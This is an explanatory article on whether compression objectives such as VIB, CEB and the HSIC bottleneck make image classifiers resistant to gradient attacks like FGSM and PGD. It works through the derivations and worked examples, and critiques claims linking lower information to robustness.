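# How representation learning objectives affect robustness to gradient-based attacks

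## Classifiers, their representations and gradient attacks

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixels of an image and returns a label, such as "7" or "panda". Most classifiers today are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights until its predicted labels agree with the known labels of many example images. Someone who knows the weights can usually find a change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the network return a wrong label. This weakness matters for security in applications such as face recognition and malware detection. It also suggests that the network relies on something other than what a person sees.

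One proposed remedy adds a term to the training loss that depends on the network's internal representation of the input, alongside the usual term for correct labels. A compression objective penalises the information that the representation keeps about the input. The versions that recur below are the variational information bottleneck (VIB) and the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB). An invariance objective encourages the network to give an image and an altered copy of it the same representation.

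### Encoder, decoder and loss

A classifier takes an input X and predicts its label Y. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, X is a list of 784 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first part of the network, the encoder, turns X into an internal code Z, called the representation. The rest, the decoder, predicts Y from Z. Where the encoder ends is a matter of choice, and *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) takes Z to be the output of some intermediate layer. The paper writes the encoder as a probability distribution p(z|x) because an encoder may add random noise, which gives the same image a slightly different code on each pass. An ordinary network is the special case with no noise.

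The decoder, q(y|z), can be very simple. In the basic experiments it is a single linear layer that computes one score per class, followed by the softmax function, which turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total.

Training needs a number for how wrong a prediction is, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label:

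L(θ, x, y) = −log q(y|z)

Here θ stands for all the weights. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 for the true label gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

The same calculation yields the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. It has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Gradient attacks use these entries to decide how to change the image. By the chain rule, the gradient combines the sensitivity of the loss to the code with the sensitivity of the code to the pixels, so an objective that acts only on Z could plausibly affect how easy the classifier is to fool.

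### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that made a network return a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, these changes made the network misclassify every digit. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

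*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) formally defines x′ as an adversarial example for x if the distance between them is small and the classifier's label for x′ differs from the true label of x. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines the term by a small, well-crafted change to a real example.

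"Small" needs a measure, and two are standard. Let δ = x′ − x be the perturbation.

- The L∞ norm (L-infinity) is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The L∞ and L2 norms can rank the same changes differently. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning one black pixel white gives a norm of 1 under both. The single-pixel change is therefore ten times as large as the shift under L∞, but smaller under L2.

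The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation norm that the attacker may use. It can be interpreted only if the norm and the pixel scale are known. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, an L∞ budget of 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255 is the same as a budget of about 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1. L2 figures can also differ in scale, because some authors average over the pixels. Szegedy and colleagues, for example, report the root-mean-square change per pixel, which converts the 2.8 above back to 0.1.

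The perturbation budget has natural lower and upper limits. Images usually store 8 bits per pixel value, so a change well below 1/255 would be lost when the file is saved. An attacker who may move every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, leaving any classifier to guess. MNIST tolerates larger budgets than photographs do because its pixels are nearly all ink or blank paper, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out, and a person can still read a digit after a sizeable shift.

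Clean accuracy is the share of test images the classifier labels correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. An attack searches for adversarial examples and can miss ones that exist, for example when the gradients don't guide the search toward them (gradient masking). Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy against the best possible attack with the same budget.

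### Why small changes add up

It is not obvious that a shift of 0.1 per pixel should matter to a classifier that copes with much heavier noise. Goodfellow and colleagues explain it by simple arithmetic in many dimensions. Take a classifier that separates threes from sevens by one linear score, s = w·x + b, and answers "3" when s is positive. Adding δ to the image changes the score by w·δ. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the attacker does best to move every pixel by the full ε, each in the direction that lowers the score. The score then falls by

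ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

With 784 pixels, a mean absolute weight of 0.02 and ε = 0.1, the score falls by 0.1 × 0.02 × 784 ≈ 1.57. If the image's score was originally 1, which the logistic function converts to a 73% probability of "3", the new score is −0.57, which gives a probability of 36%, and the predicted label flips.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect on the score. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel. With every weight at 0.02 in size, the score typically shifts by about 0.056, one twenty-eighth of the attacker's 1.57. The gap widens with image size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an attacker with the same budget would move its score by 6.1 if the weights were also the same size. For real digits, 1.57 is an upper limit because a pixel already at 0 cannot go lower.

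Under an L2 budget, the largest possible shift is ε‖w‖₂, which is 0.056 for the example's weights and ε = 0.1. An L2 attack with this budget is therefore very weak here, while an L∞ attack with the same budget is strong.

### One gradient step, and many

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their usual components keep them close to linear over short distances. If so, the input gradient can play the part of the weight vector. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of full size:

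x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This formula gives the best attack on the linear classifier above. For a deep network, the attack is only as good as the straight-line approximation, which can be poor over a large distance ε.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) corrects its course as it goes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat an attack as a search for the point of highest loss within the budget, and they run that search in small steps. The attack begins at a random point x⁰ in the allowed region around x, and then repeats

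xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the result to the nearest allowed point. Under an L∞ budget the projection works pixel by pixel. If a pixel began at 0.50 and the budget is 0.1, a step that takes it to 0.61 ends at 0.60. The attack also has to keep every value between 0 and 1. Under an L2 budget, the step usually follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length α, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation whenever its length exceeds ε. (The attack climbs the loss; the word "descent" is there because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

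The random start matters because the loss around an image can have many separate peaks, and the gradient at the image itself points towards only some of them. An attacker can also rerun PGD from new random points. Each new run is called a restart, and an input counts as broken if any run succeeds.

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 with 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, they trained with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and 7 steps of 2. The 40 MNIST steps can move a pixel by up to 0.4, enough to go from its original value to the edge of the allowed region, but a pixel that starts at one edge would need 60 steps to reach the other.

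Both attacks are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker knows the architecture and the weights. For a network with random noise inside, Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know the distribution of the noise but not the particular draw at test time, which matters for noisy encoders. Both attacks are also untargeted as written, since any wrong label will do. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for one chosen wrong label, which is harder. Athalye and colleagues preferred targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, because confusing two breeds of dog is hardly a meaningful failure. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include 118 dog breeds, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

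### Adversarial training

The standard defence, and the usual yardstick for any other, is to train on attacked inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, giving equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on attacked ones. Mądry and colleagues restated the goal as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The E stands for the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. Each round runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. The next round needs new attacks because the weights have changed.

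For the linear classifier, the worst-case loss can be computed directly, without a search. With y = +1 for threes and −1 for sevens, and s as the image's score, it is log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y·s)), so training has to push every score past zero, on the correct side, by more than ε‖w‖₁. Deep networks have no such formula, so it matters how well the inner search finds damaging perturbations. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large ε, the networks overfitted to that attack and had no resistance to PGD.

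The method takes a lot of computation, because seven PGD steps per batch require seven extra forward and backward passes through the network before each weight update. It also usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, according to the US standards institute NIST (2025), which nevertheless counts adversarial training among the three kinds of defence that have proved resilient. The protection depends on the kind of perturbation used in training, and Athalye and colleagues caution that training on L∞ attacks alone gives only limited robustness under other distance measures.

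### Mutual information

Compression objectives need a measure of how much a code "keeps", and the measure is mutual information: how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a code Z and a label Y that take separate values it is

I(Z;Y) = Σ p(z,y) · log₂ [ p(z,y) / (p(z)·p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. Suppose half the images are threes and half are sevens. Before anyone looks, the uncertainty about the label is one bit, the same as for a fair coin. A code that always settles the label has I(Z;Y) = 1 bit, and a code unrelated to the label has 0. Now let the code be a single binary digit that agrees with the label nine times in ten, whichever the class. Its mutual information with the label is 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits. Ten errors in a hundred cost nearly half the information. Natural logarithms give the answer in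 nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

I(X;Z) is the mutual information between the image and its code. Suppose a noiseless code records a two-class label and whether the pen stroke is thick or thin, and that the two are independent and evenly split. Then I(X;Z) is 2 bits, while I(Z;Y) is still 1 bit. The stroke bit doesn't help predict the label, and a compression objective is meant to remove such information. Distinguishing ten equally common classes takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so compressing I(X;Z) below that must reduce accuracy.

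### The image sets and the question

Four image sets supply nearly all the evidence. MNIST (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*) has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Fashion-MNIST (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017, *Fashion-MNIST*) was designed as a harder replacement, with the same format and number of images but showing ten kinds of clothing, shoes and bags. CIFAR-10, created by Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles. ImageNet usually means the 1,000-category benchmark from the competition described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). It has over a million training images and, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), 50,000 validation and 100,000 test images.

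Changing only the representation objective, with no attacked inputs in training, might make a classifier harder to fool. Alemi and colleagues offered the intuition that a noisy, compressed encoder maps each image to a spread of codes, so small, idiosyncratic changes to the pixels should be less able to affect the classifier. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) gave a reason for doubt in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. Unlike adversarial training, the compression losses do not explicitly penalise mislabelling an image perturbed within the attack budget, so the network can still put a decision boundary right beside the original image.

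## Training a classifier to compress its input

Compression objectives go back to 1999, when Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed a trade-off between two mutual informations, which they called the information bottleneck. In the notation of Alemi and colleagues, training should maximise

I(Z;Y) − β · I(Z;X)

The number β is the amount the score drops for each bit of information Z carries about the image. The two-bit code from the earlier example, which recorded the label and the thickness of the pen stroke, scores 1 − 2β. A code with the label alone scores 1 − β, which is higher for any positive β. Once β reaches 1, no code scores higher than an empty one, because the encoder's only input is the image and Z therefore cannot carry more information about the label than about the image.

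### Two bounds, one loss

Neither I(Z;Y) nor I(Z;X) can be computed directly for a neural network. I(Z;Y) depends on p(y|z), the true probability of each label given the code, which requires averaging over every image that could have produced that code. I(Z;X) depends on p(z), the distribution of codes over all possible images. The encoder gives p(z|x) for each image, but the average over all images has no closed form. Exact solutions exist when X, Y and Z are all discrete or all jointly Gaussian, but most work with images meets neither condition.

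Estimating mutual information from samples is also hard. Poole et al. (2019) found in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that existing lower bounds have high bias or high variance when the mutual information is large. A lower bound is unsuitable for minimizing I(Z;X) anyway, because training could push the bound down while the true value stayed high.

VIB replaces each unknown distribution with a tractable approximation and uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to determine the sign of the resulting error. The KL divergence D(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. It is zero if p and q are identical and positive otherwise.

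For the label term, start from I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + E[log p(y|z)], where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the image. Put the decoder q(y|z) in place of p(y|z). Because the KL divergence between them cannot be negative, the average log-probability can only fall:

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)]

The dataset fixes H(Y), so training can ignore it. The remaining term is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, which means that ordinary classifier training already maximises a lower bound on I(Z;Y). (*Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (2024) derives a different bound by putting another entropy term in the place of H(Y).)

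For the input term, start from I(Z;X) = E[log p(z|x)/p(z)] and replace p(z) with a distribution r(z) of the designer's choosing, the prior. The same argument now gives an upper bound:

I(Z;X) ≤ E[ D( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) ]

The bound exceeds the true value by D(p(z)‖r(z)), so it is exact only if the prior matches the overall distribution of codes. Putting the two bounds together and changing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

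L_VIB = E[ −log q(y|z) ] + β · E[ D( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) ]

### The Gaussian encoder and what it pays

The loss needs a noisy encoder because, as *Class-Conditional Compression and Disentanglement* (2019) points out, the information bottleneck functional is infinite for a noiseless network with continuous inputs. Roughly speaking, a real number of unlimited precision can encode a whole image in its digits.

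Alemi and colleagues' encoder therefore outputs two numbers for each of K dimensions, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and draws the code from the corresponding Gaussian distributions. Their prior is a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) in every dimension, and it stays fixed during training. This choice is still in use, for example in *Hyper-VIB* (2025), which applies VIB to communication systems. It gives the KL penalty a simple formula, per dimension and in nats:

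½ ( μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ² )

Suppose the encoder gives an image a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in some dimension. The penalty is ½(4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39) ≈ 2.32 nats, or 3.34 bits. Moving the mean away from zero accounts for 2 nats, and reducing the standard deviation accounts for the other 0.32. A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image adds no penalty, but its value is pure noise that doesn't depend on the image. To tell images apart, the encoder has to move their means apart or reduce the noise, and both increase the penalty.

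Training needs the gradient of the loss with respect to μ and σ, and a random draw seems to stand in the way. The reparameterisation trick writes the draw as

z = μ + σ · ε, with ε from a standard normal distribution

The randomness now comes from ε, which doesn't depend on the weights. If ε is −1.2, the example above gives z = 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. Raising μ by 0.01 would raise z by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 would lower it by 0.012. The chain rule therefore applies to the sampling step as it would to any other layer. A single draw per image gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, so a VIB training step takes little more computation than an ordinary one. Each step runs the encoder, draws ε, computes z, adds the cross-entropy to β times the penalty, and updates the weights.

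### A separate prior for each class

With a single fixed prior, the VIB penalty can be much larger than I(Z;X). Suppose the code has one dimension, every digit 3 gets mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and every digit 7 gets mean −2 and the same standard deviation. The code reveals only the class, so if the classes are equally common, I(Z;X) is almost exactly one bit, or 0.69 nats. The VIB penalty is 2.32 nats, about 1.6 nats higher, because the two narrow clusters together are very different from the standard normal prior.

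The trade-off also charges for the label information that it is trying to maximise. By the chain rule of mutual information,

I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

The last term, the residual information, is what the code still reveals about the image to someone who already knows the label. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, proposed penalising only this residue. It equals E[log p(z|x)/p(z|y)], and p(z|y), the distribution of codes within a class, is again unknown. CEB replaces it with a learned distribution b(z|y), one for each class. By the same KL argument as before, the result is an upper bound:

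L_CEB = E[ −log q(y|z) ] + e^(−ρ) · E[ D( p(z|x) ‖ b(z|y) ) ]

In the example, the class priors b(z|y) can match the two clusters exactly. The penalty then equals the true residual information, which is zero. Training uses these priors to compute the penalty, but an ordinary decoder can classify new images without them.

*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) describes a version that is easy to add to an existing network. It removes the final layer, adds standard normal noise to the feature vector f(x), and passes the result to a new linear classifier. It also learns one mean vector m_y per class. Because the encoder and the class prior both have a standard deviation of 1, the KL penalty reduces to ½‖f(x) − m_y‖², half the squared distance between the features and their class mean. The VIB formula in the paper's journal version has a minus sign before the compression term,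 where a loss needs a plus.

The compression strengths in VIB and CEB are on different scales. Substituting the chain rule into the trade-off gives (1 − β)·I(Z;Y) − β·I(X;Z|Y). Dividing by 1 − β leaves the residual information, I(X;Z|Y), with weight β/(1 − β), which equals e^(−ρ) when β = 1/(1 + e^ρ). Fischer and others attach β to the label term instead, so their β is the reciprocal of the one used here and a large value means weak compression.

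| ρ | β as used here | β in the reciprocal convention | CEB weight e^(−ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 1.37 | 2.72 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 3.72 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 21.1 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 149 | 0.0067 |
| 6.9 | 0.0010 | 1,000 | 0.0010 |

The conversion is exact for the mutual informations but only rough for the trained losses, because their bounds are loose by different amounts.

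Fischer and Alemi describe CEB as a tighter approximation to the information bottleneck than VIB, arguing that a prior that ignores the class gives a looser upper bound on the residual information. This is true in the two-cluster example with a standard normal prior, but not in general. If VIB can learn its prior, it can use a mixture of the same two clusters, which lowers its penalty to the correct 0.69 nats.

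Geiger and Fischer (2020) showed in *A Comparison of Variational Bounds for the Information Bottleneck Functional* that, in general, the VIB and CEB losses both exceed the exact trade-off by an error from an ill-fitting prior plus an error from an ill-fitting decoder. CEB gives the decoder's error less weight, but its prior error is at least as large as VIB's if VIB uses the matching mixture as its prior, so either bound can be tighter. Fischer had reported better accuracy for CEB than for VIB. Geiger and Fischer conclude that tightness cannot be the reason, and suggest instead that class-specific priors give the code useful properties.

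### Penalising the size of the code

Kirsch, Lyle and Gal (2020), in *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks*, dispense with priors altogether. Their simplest loss adds Gaussian noise to the features and penalises the squared length of the result:

L = −log q(y|z) + γ‖z‖², with z = f(x) + ε

Limiting the mean squared length of the code z limits the residual information through a chain of upper bounds. The residual information equals H(Z|Y) − H(Z|X), the entropy (spread) of the codes within a class minus the entropy that remains once the image is known. With suitably scaled noise, H(Z|X) is never negative, so the residual information is at most H(Z|Y), which is at most H(Z). The Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so limiting the variance limits H(Z), and limiting the mean squared length of z limits the variance. Each step loosens the bound, but the mean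 squared length can be computed in one line of code.

The noise is essential because the entropy of a continuous variable has no lower limit. Halving every coordinate of a 128-dimensional code lowers its entropy by 128 × 0.69 ≈ 89 nats, and if the decoder's weights double at the same time, every prediction stays the same. A network without noise could therefore reduce the penalty indefinitely without discarding any information. When the noise has a fixed size, shrinking the code makes the noise larger relative to it, and doubling the decoder's weights can't undo this because it amplifies the noise as well.

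Kirsch and colleagues showed this on MNIST by rescaling a 128-dimensional code after every training epoch and adjusting the decoder to compensate. Without noise, the error rate did not change until the numbers became too small for the computer's arithmetic, whereas adding noise made it rise steadily as the entropy approached zero. Their noise has a variance of 1/(2πe) ≈ 0.059 per dimension, which makes its own entropy zero, though they note that any Gaussian noise would work for training.

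The squared-length penalty is closely related to VIB. If the encoder's standard deviation is constant, training can change only the ½μ² term in each dimension of the VIB penalty, so the two losses coincide when β = 2γ. Kirsch and colleagues also tried penalising the logarithm of the code's variance, overall or within each class. The within-class version did worse, probably because a batch of 128 images contains only about 13 from each of ten classes. Doubling the batch size improved its results.

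### Choosing the settings

Alemi and colleagues' MNIST network has a fully connected encoder with layers of 784, 1,024, 1,024 and 2K units, where K = 256. Half of the 512 outputs are the means. The other half, a, become standard deviations through ln(1 + e^(a−5)), which keeps them positive and makes them small at first. The decoder is one linear layer. Training runs for 200 epochs in batches of 100 images, using Adam with an initial learning rate of 10⁻⁴, and there is no other regularisation. Pixels run from −1 to 1, so an L∞ budget of 0.2 on this scale equals 0.1 on the usual scale of 0 to 1.

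The width of the bottleneck, K, matters less than one might expect, because an unused dimension can match the prior and add nothing to the compression penalty. With a very narrow code (K = 2), however, MNIST accuracy was worse and the gap between training and test performance was larger. Fischer used only four dimensions for Fashion-MNIST, but paired them with a more flexible decoder and gave each Gaussian a full covariance matrix. In Fischer and Alemi's networks, the existing architecture sets the width, which is 2,048 for the ResNet-50 image classifier.

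The compression strength, β, is the setting most likely to make training fail. If it is too high, the code collapses, so every image gets nearly the same distribution of codes and accuracy falls to chance. In a ten-class problem with balanced classes, a collapsed model has a cross-entropy of about ln 10 ≈ 2.3, an accuracy of 10% and a KL penalty near zero. On MNIST with K = 256, the error rate rose sharply once β passed about 10⁻². Alemi and colleagues associate this point with I(X;Z) falling below the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits.

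An ideal encoder should tolerate far more compression than that, so the starting point of training is probably part of the cause. If the raw outputs start near zero, the initial standard deviations are about 0.0067, which gives a KL divergence from the prior of 4.5 nats per dimension, or about 1,150 nats in total. At β = 10⁻² the penalty would start at 11.5, five times the loss from pure guessing, and the quickest way to reduce the loss would be to move every code to the prior. This would also explain why the two-dimensional model still predicted well at β = 10⁻¹.

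When labels are noisy, even an ideal encoder can compress its input only so far before it learns nothing. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, proved that every dataset has a threshold beyond which the empty code is the best solution. They trained VIB models to separate zeros from ones on MNIST after flipping a fifth of the labels. The models learned nothing when β was above about 0.31 (3.25 in the paper's reciprocal convention). That is slightly lower than the paper's formula for two equally common classes with this much noise, which guarantees that an ideal encoder can learn at any β below 0.36. With heavier label noise, the threshold could drop to about 0.002.

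Limited network capacity acts like extra label noise, which is consistent with Fischer and Alemi's results. They trained 25 CEB networks on CIFAR-10 with ρ from −1 to 5, and all those with ρ below 1 collapsed. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 failed to train at ρ = 0, but the deeper ResNet-152 could train at that value after some extra tuning.

Fischer and Alemi started with almost no compression and added it gradually, which they found made low values of ρ much easier to train and did not seem to harm the final result. On CIFAR-10, they lowered ρ from 100 to 10 over two epochs. Once training accuracy had passed 20%, they moved ρ to its target over one more epoch. On ImageNet, the change took 12,000 steps.

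Collapse is the correct outcome when there is nothing to learn. When Fischer gave Fashion-MNIST images fixed random labels, ordinary networks began memorising the labels after about 40 epochs, but the VIB and CEB models with ρ below 6 had not learned them after 100.

If compression is too weak, the encoder's standard deviations shrink towards zero during training, because noise only makes the cross-entropy worse. The code becomes nearly deterministic, the regularising effect fades, and test error on MNIST rises above training error. Alemi and colleagues got their best MNIST results at intermediate values of β, between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², where the KL penalty was between 10 and 100 bits. The penalty is an upper bound on the information the code holds about the input, so the code may have held much less. Finding the best β normally takes a separate training run for each candidate value, although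 *Flexible Variational Information Bottleneck* (2024) proposes a way to get models for all values from a single run.

One sample per input is enough for training. With several, one can either average their losses or take the loss of their average probability. For example, if two samples give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average loss is 1.20, while the loss of the average probability is 0.69. The derivation of VIB calls for averaging the losses. Kirsch and colleagues, using dropout as the source of noise, found that this also led to lower training error on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

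To make predictions, Alemi and colleagues averaged the decoder's probabilities over 12 draws of the code. They say they had no particular reason for choosing 12, but more draws did not seem to help. Averaging improved accuracy at intermediate values of β but gave little advantage where accuracy was highest.

The alternative is to skip sampling and decode the mean. Fischer and Alemi do this for all their test results, so their finished classifiers are deterministic. Alemi and colleagues also tried it in their attack experiments, by setting every standard deviation to zero, and saw no noticeable difference. Decoding the mean can go wrong if the decoder has learned to rely on the spread of the codes, so comparing clean accuracy with and without sampling is sensible. The choice also changes the classifier under attack, since predictions from samples give the attacker noisy gradients. A report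 of robust accuracy should therefore state which method it used.

### Accuracy on clean images

With K = 256, β = 10⁻³ and 12 samples, VIB had a test error of 1.13% on MNIST, against 1.38% for an ordinary network, a difference of 25 of the 10,000 test images. Dropout had an error of 1.34%. The confidence penalty and label smoothing, which both discourage overconfident predictions, had errors of 1.36% and 1.40%. Earlier work with slightly different settings had reported 1.17% for the confidence penalty, only 0.04 percentage points above VIB's error.

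Kirsch and colleagues could not reproduce the 1.13% error in five attempts with the same architecture and optimiser, although their own simpler losses did reach it. VIB appears to be a reasonable regulariser on MNIST, but there is little evidence that it beats the alternatives.

In the ImageNet experiment, Alemi and colleagues trained only a small VIB classifier, using as input the 1,536 numbers from the second-to-last layer of a pretrained network, Inception-ResNet-v2. With β = 0.01 it classified 80.12% of the validation images correctly, compared with 78.87% with β = 0 and 78.75% for a deterministic version. The original network was slightly better than all three, at 80.4%. The larger effect was on the KL penalty, which fell from over 10,000 bits at β = 0 to about 45 at β = 0.01. Distinguishing 1,000 equally common categories takes about 10 bits, so even the compressed code could hold much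 besides the label.

### Why compression might give robustness

Alemi and colleagues' two-dimensional MNIST model illustrates their intuition that a noisy code blocks small changes to the pixels. They drew each test image's distribution of codes as an ellipse. As β increased, the ellipses grew relative to the distances between them. At β = 10⁻¹, the ellipses for images of the same digit overlapped so much that one could hardly tell which image had produced a given code, though the digit was still clear. If the code no longer shows which image of a 3 produced it, a slight change to that image might not show up in the code either.

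Fischer calls a feature of an image non-robust if it helps to predict the label but is easy for an attacker to alter. Fischer reasons that a network that keeps only the necessary information should weight each feature in proportion to its value for prediction. An attacker would then have to change a non-robust feature much more to alter the prediction, perhaps by more than the perturbation budget allows. Fischer presents this as a hypothesis to test by experiment and does not prove it. The compression penalties measure how well the code separates the images in the dataset from one another, not how far the code of a single image moves when its pixels change slightly.

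## Why keeping less information need not reduce sensitivity

A noisy code can hide a small change to the input. Suppose an encoder gives an image a code with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and an attack moves the mean to 2.02. The old and new distributions overlap so much that any decoder's probability for a label, averaged over the noise, can change by at most about 0.016. If the attack instead moved the mean to −2, eight standard deviations away, the noise would hide almost none of the change.

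The argument therefore holds only if the encoder maps small changes in the pixels to small changes in the code and the classifier predicts from sampled codes. Classifiers that decode the mean, as Fischer and Alemi's do, have no noise at test time to mask those changes.

Compression does not obviously limit how far an attacker can move a code, though recent work sometimes assumes it does. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) states that a lower bottleneck loss indicates higher robustness, and *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) bases a defence on the same bottleneck trade-off.

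### The HSIC bottleneck and its theorems

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, tried to prove the link with a different measure of dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC relies on a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two items. A Gaussian kernel gives identical items a score of 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the items move apart. Roughly speaking, HSIC(X,Z) is large when images with similar pixels also have similar codes, and zero when the code is independent of the image. For a batch of n images the estimate is

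HSIC(X,Z) ≈ tr(K_X H K_Z H) / (n − 1)²

K_X and K_Z are tables of similarity scores for all pairs of images and all pairs of codes, H subtracts the row or column averages, and tr adds up the diagonal. The calculation needs no prior and no noise, so it works for an ordinary deterministic network. The training loss applies it to the output Z_j of every layer:

L = cross-entropy + λ_x Σ HSIC(X,Z_j) − λ_y Σ HSIC(Y,Z_j)

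The λ_x term reduces dependence on the image, and the λ_y term preserves dependence on the label.

In one of two theorems about classifiers with a single output h(x), Wang and colleagues state that HSIC(X,Z) is at least a constant times the variance of h(X) over the data. This variance includes the differences between classes that a classifier is supposed to produce. A perfect classifier that outputs +1 for threes and −1 for sevens has a variance of 1, however easy it is to attack.

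The other theorem deals with perturbations. It assumes that the pixels are independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation σ. For an L∞ budget r and d pixels, it states that every allowed δ satisfies

E|h(X+δ) − h(X)| ≤ C · r · d · HSIC(X,Z)/σ + o(r)

C combines the limits on the functions involved with a factor that grows slowly as r shrinks, and o(r) stands for terms that become negligible relative to r when the budget is very small. The theorem therefore gives no definite guarantee at a budget such as 0.3 on MNIST, where the pixels are also far from Gaussian.

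The bound also averages over all images for a single fixed δ, whereas an attacker chooses a new δ for each image. If the slopes are equal in size but their signs vary at random from image to image, a fixed δ changes the score no more than random noise does. Random noise moved the linear classifier's score only one twenty-eighth as far as an attack did.

A more serious problem is that the proof bounds the average slope of h for each pixel, then treats the result as a bound on the average absolute slope. The two differ because positive and negative slopes cancel in the average slope. For a single standard normal input and h(x) = cos(10x), the average slope is zero, but the average absolute slope is about 6.4. Changing x by 0.31 can take the output from 1 to −1.

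The same function is a counterexample to the idea that low HSIC means low sensitivity. With Gaussian kernels of width 1, the HSIC between x and cos(10x) is practically zero, because even similar inputs produce outputs across the whole range. Yet the output's variance is about a half, which the variance theorem would allow only with an unusually large constant. The theorem's proof assumes that the kernel's function space, suitably rescaled, contains every bounded continuous function. This doesn't account for rapidly oscillating functions, which have enormous norms under a Gaussian kernel even if their values are small.

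The case for the HSIC penalty therefore rests on experiments, and in these a lower HSIC(X,Z) did not always go with more robustness. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues' regularised network withstood 20-step PGD better than a plain network, even though HSIC(X,Z) was higher at its last hidden layer (6.07 against 3.45).

### What happens between the data points

Mutual information is an average over the data distribution. An attack searches for the worst point near a particular image, and that point is often one the data distribution would never produce. How the encoder behaves at such points does not affect I(X;Z) or I(Z;Y).

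*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) illustrates this with two networks that agree on all the data but change at different rates where there is no data. A simpler version has one class of inputs between 0 and 1 and another between 2 and 3. One network switches its output from 0 to 1 at x = 1.5, and the other switches at x = 1.01. Their information scores are identical, and more data from the same distribution would not reveal the difference. However, an input at x = 1 can move by almost 0.5 before the first network mislabels it, but by only 0.01 before the second does.

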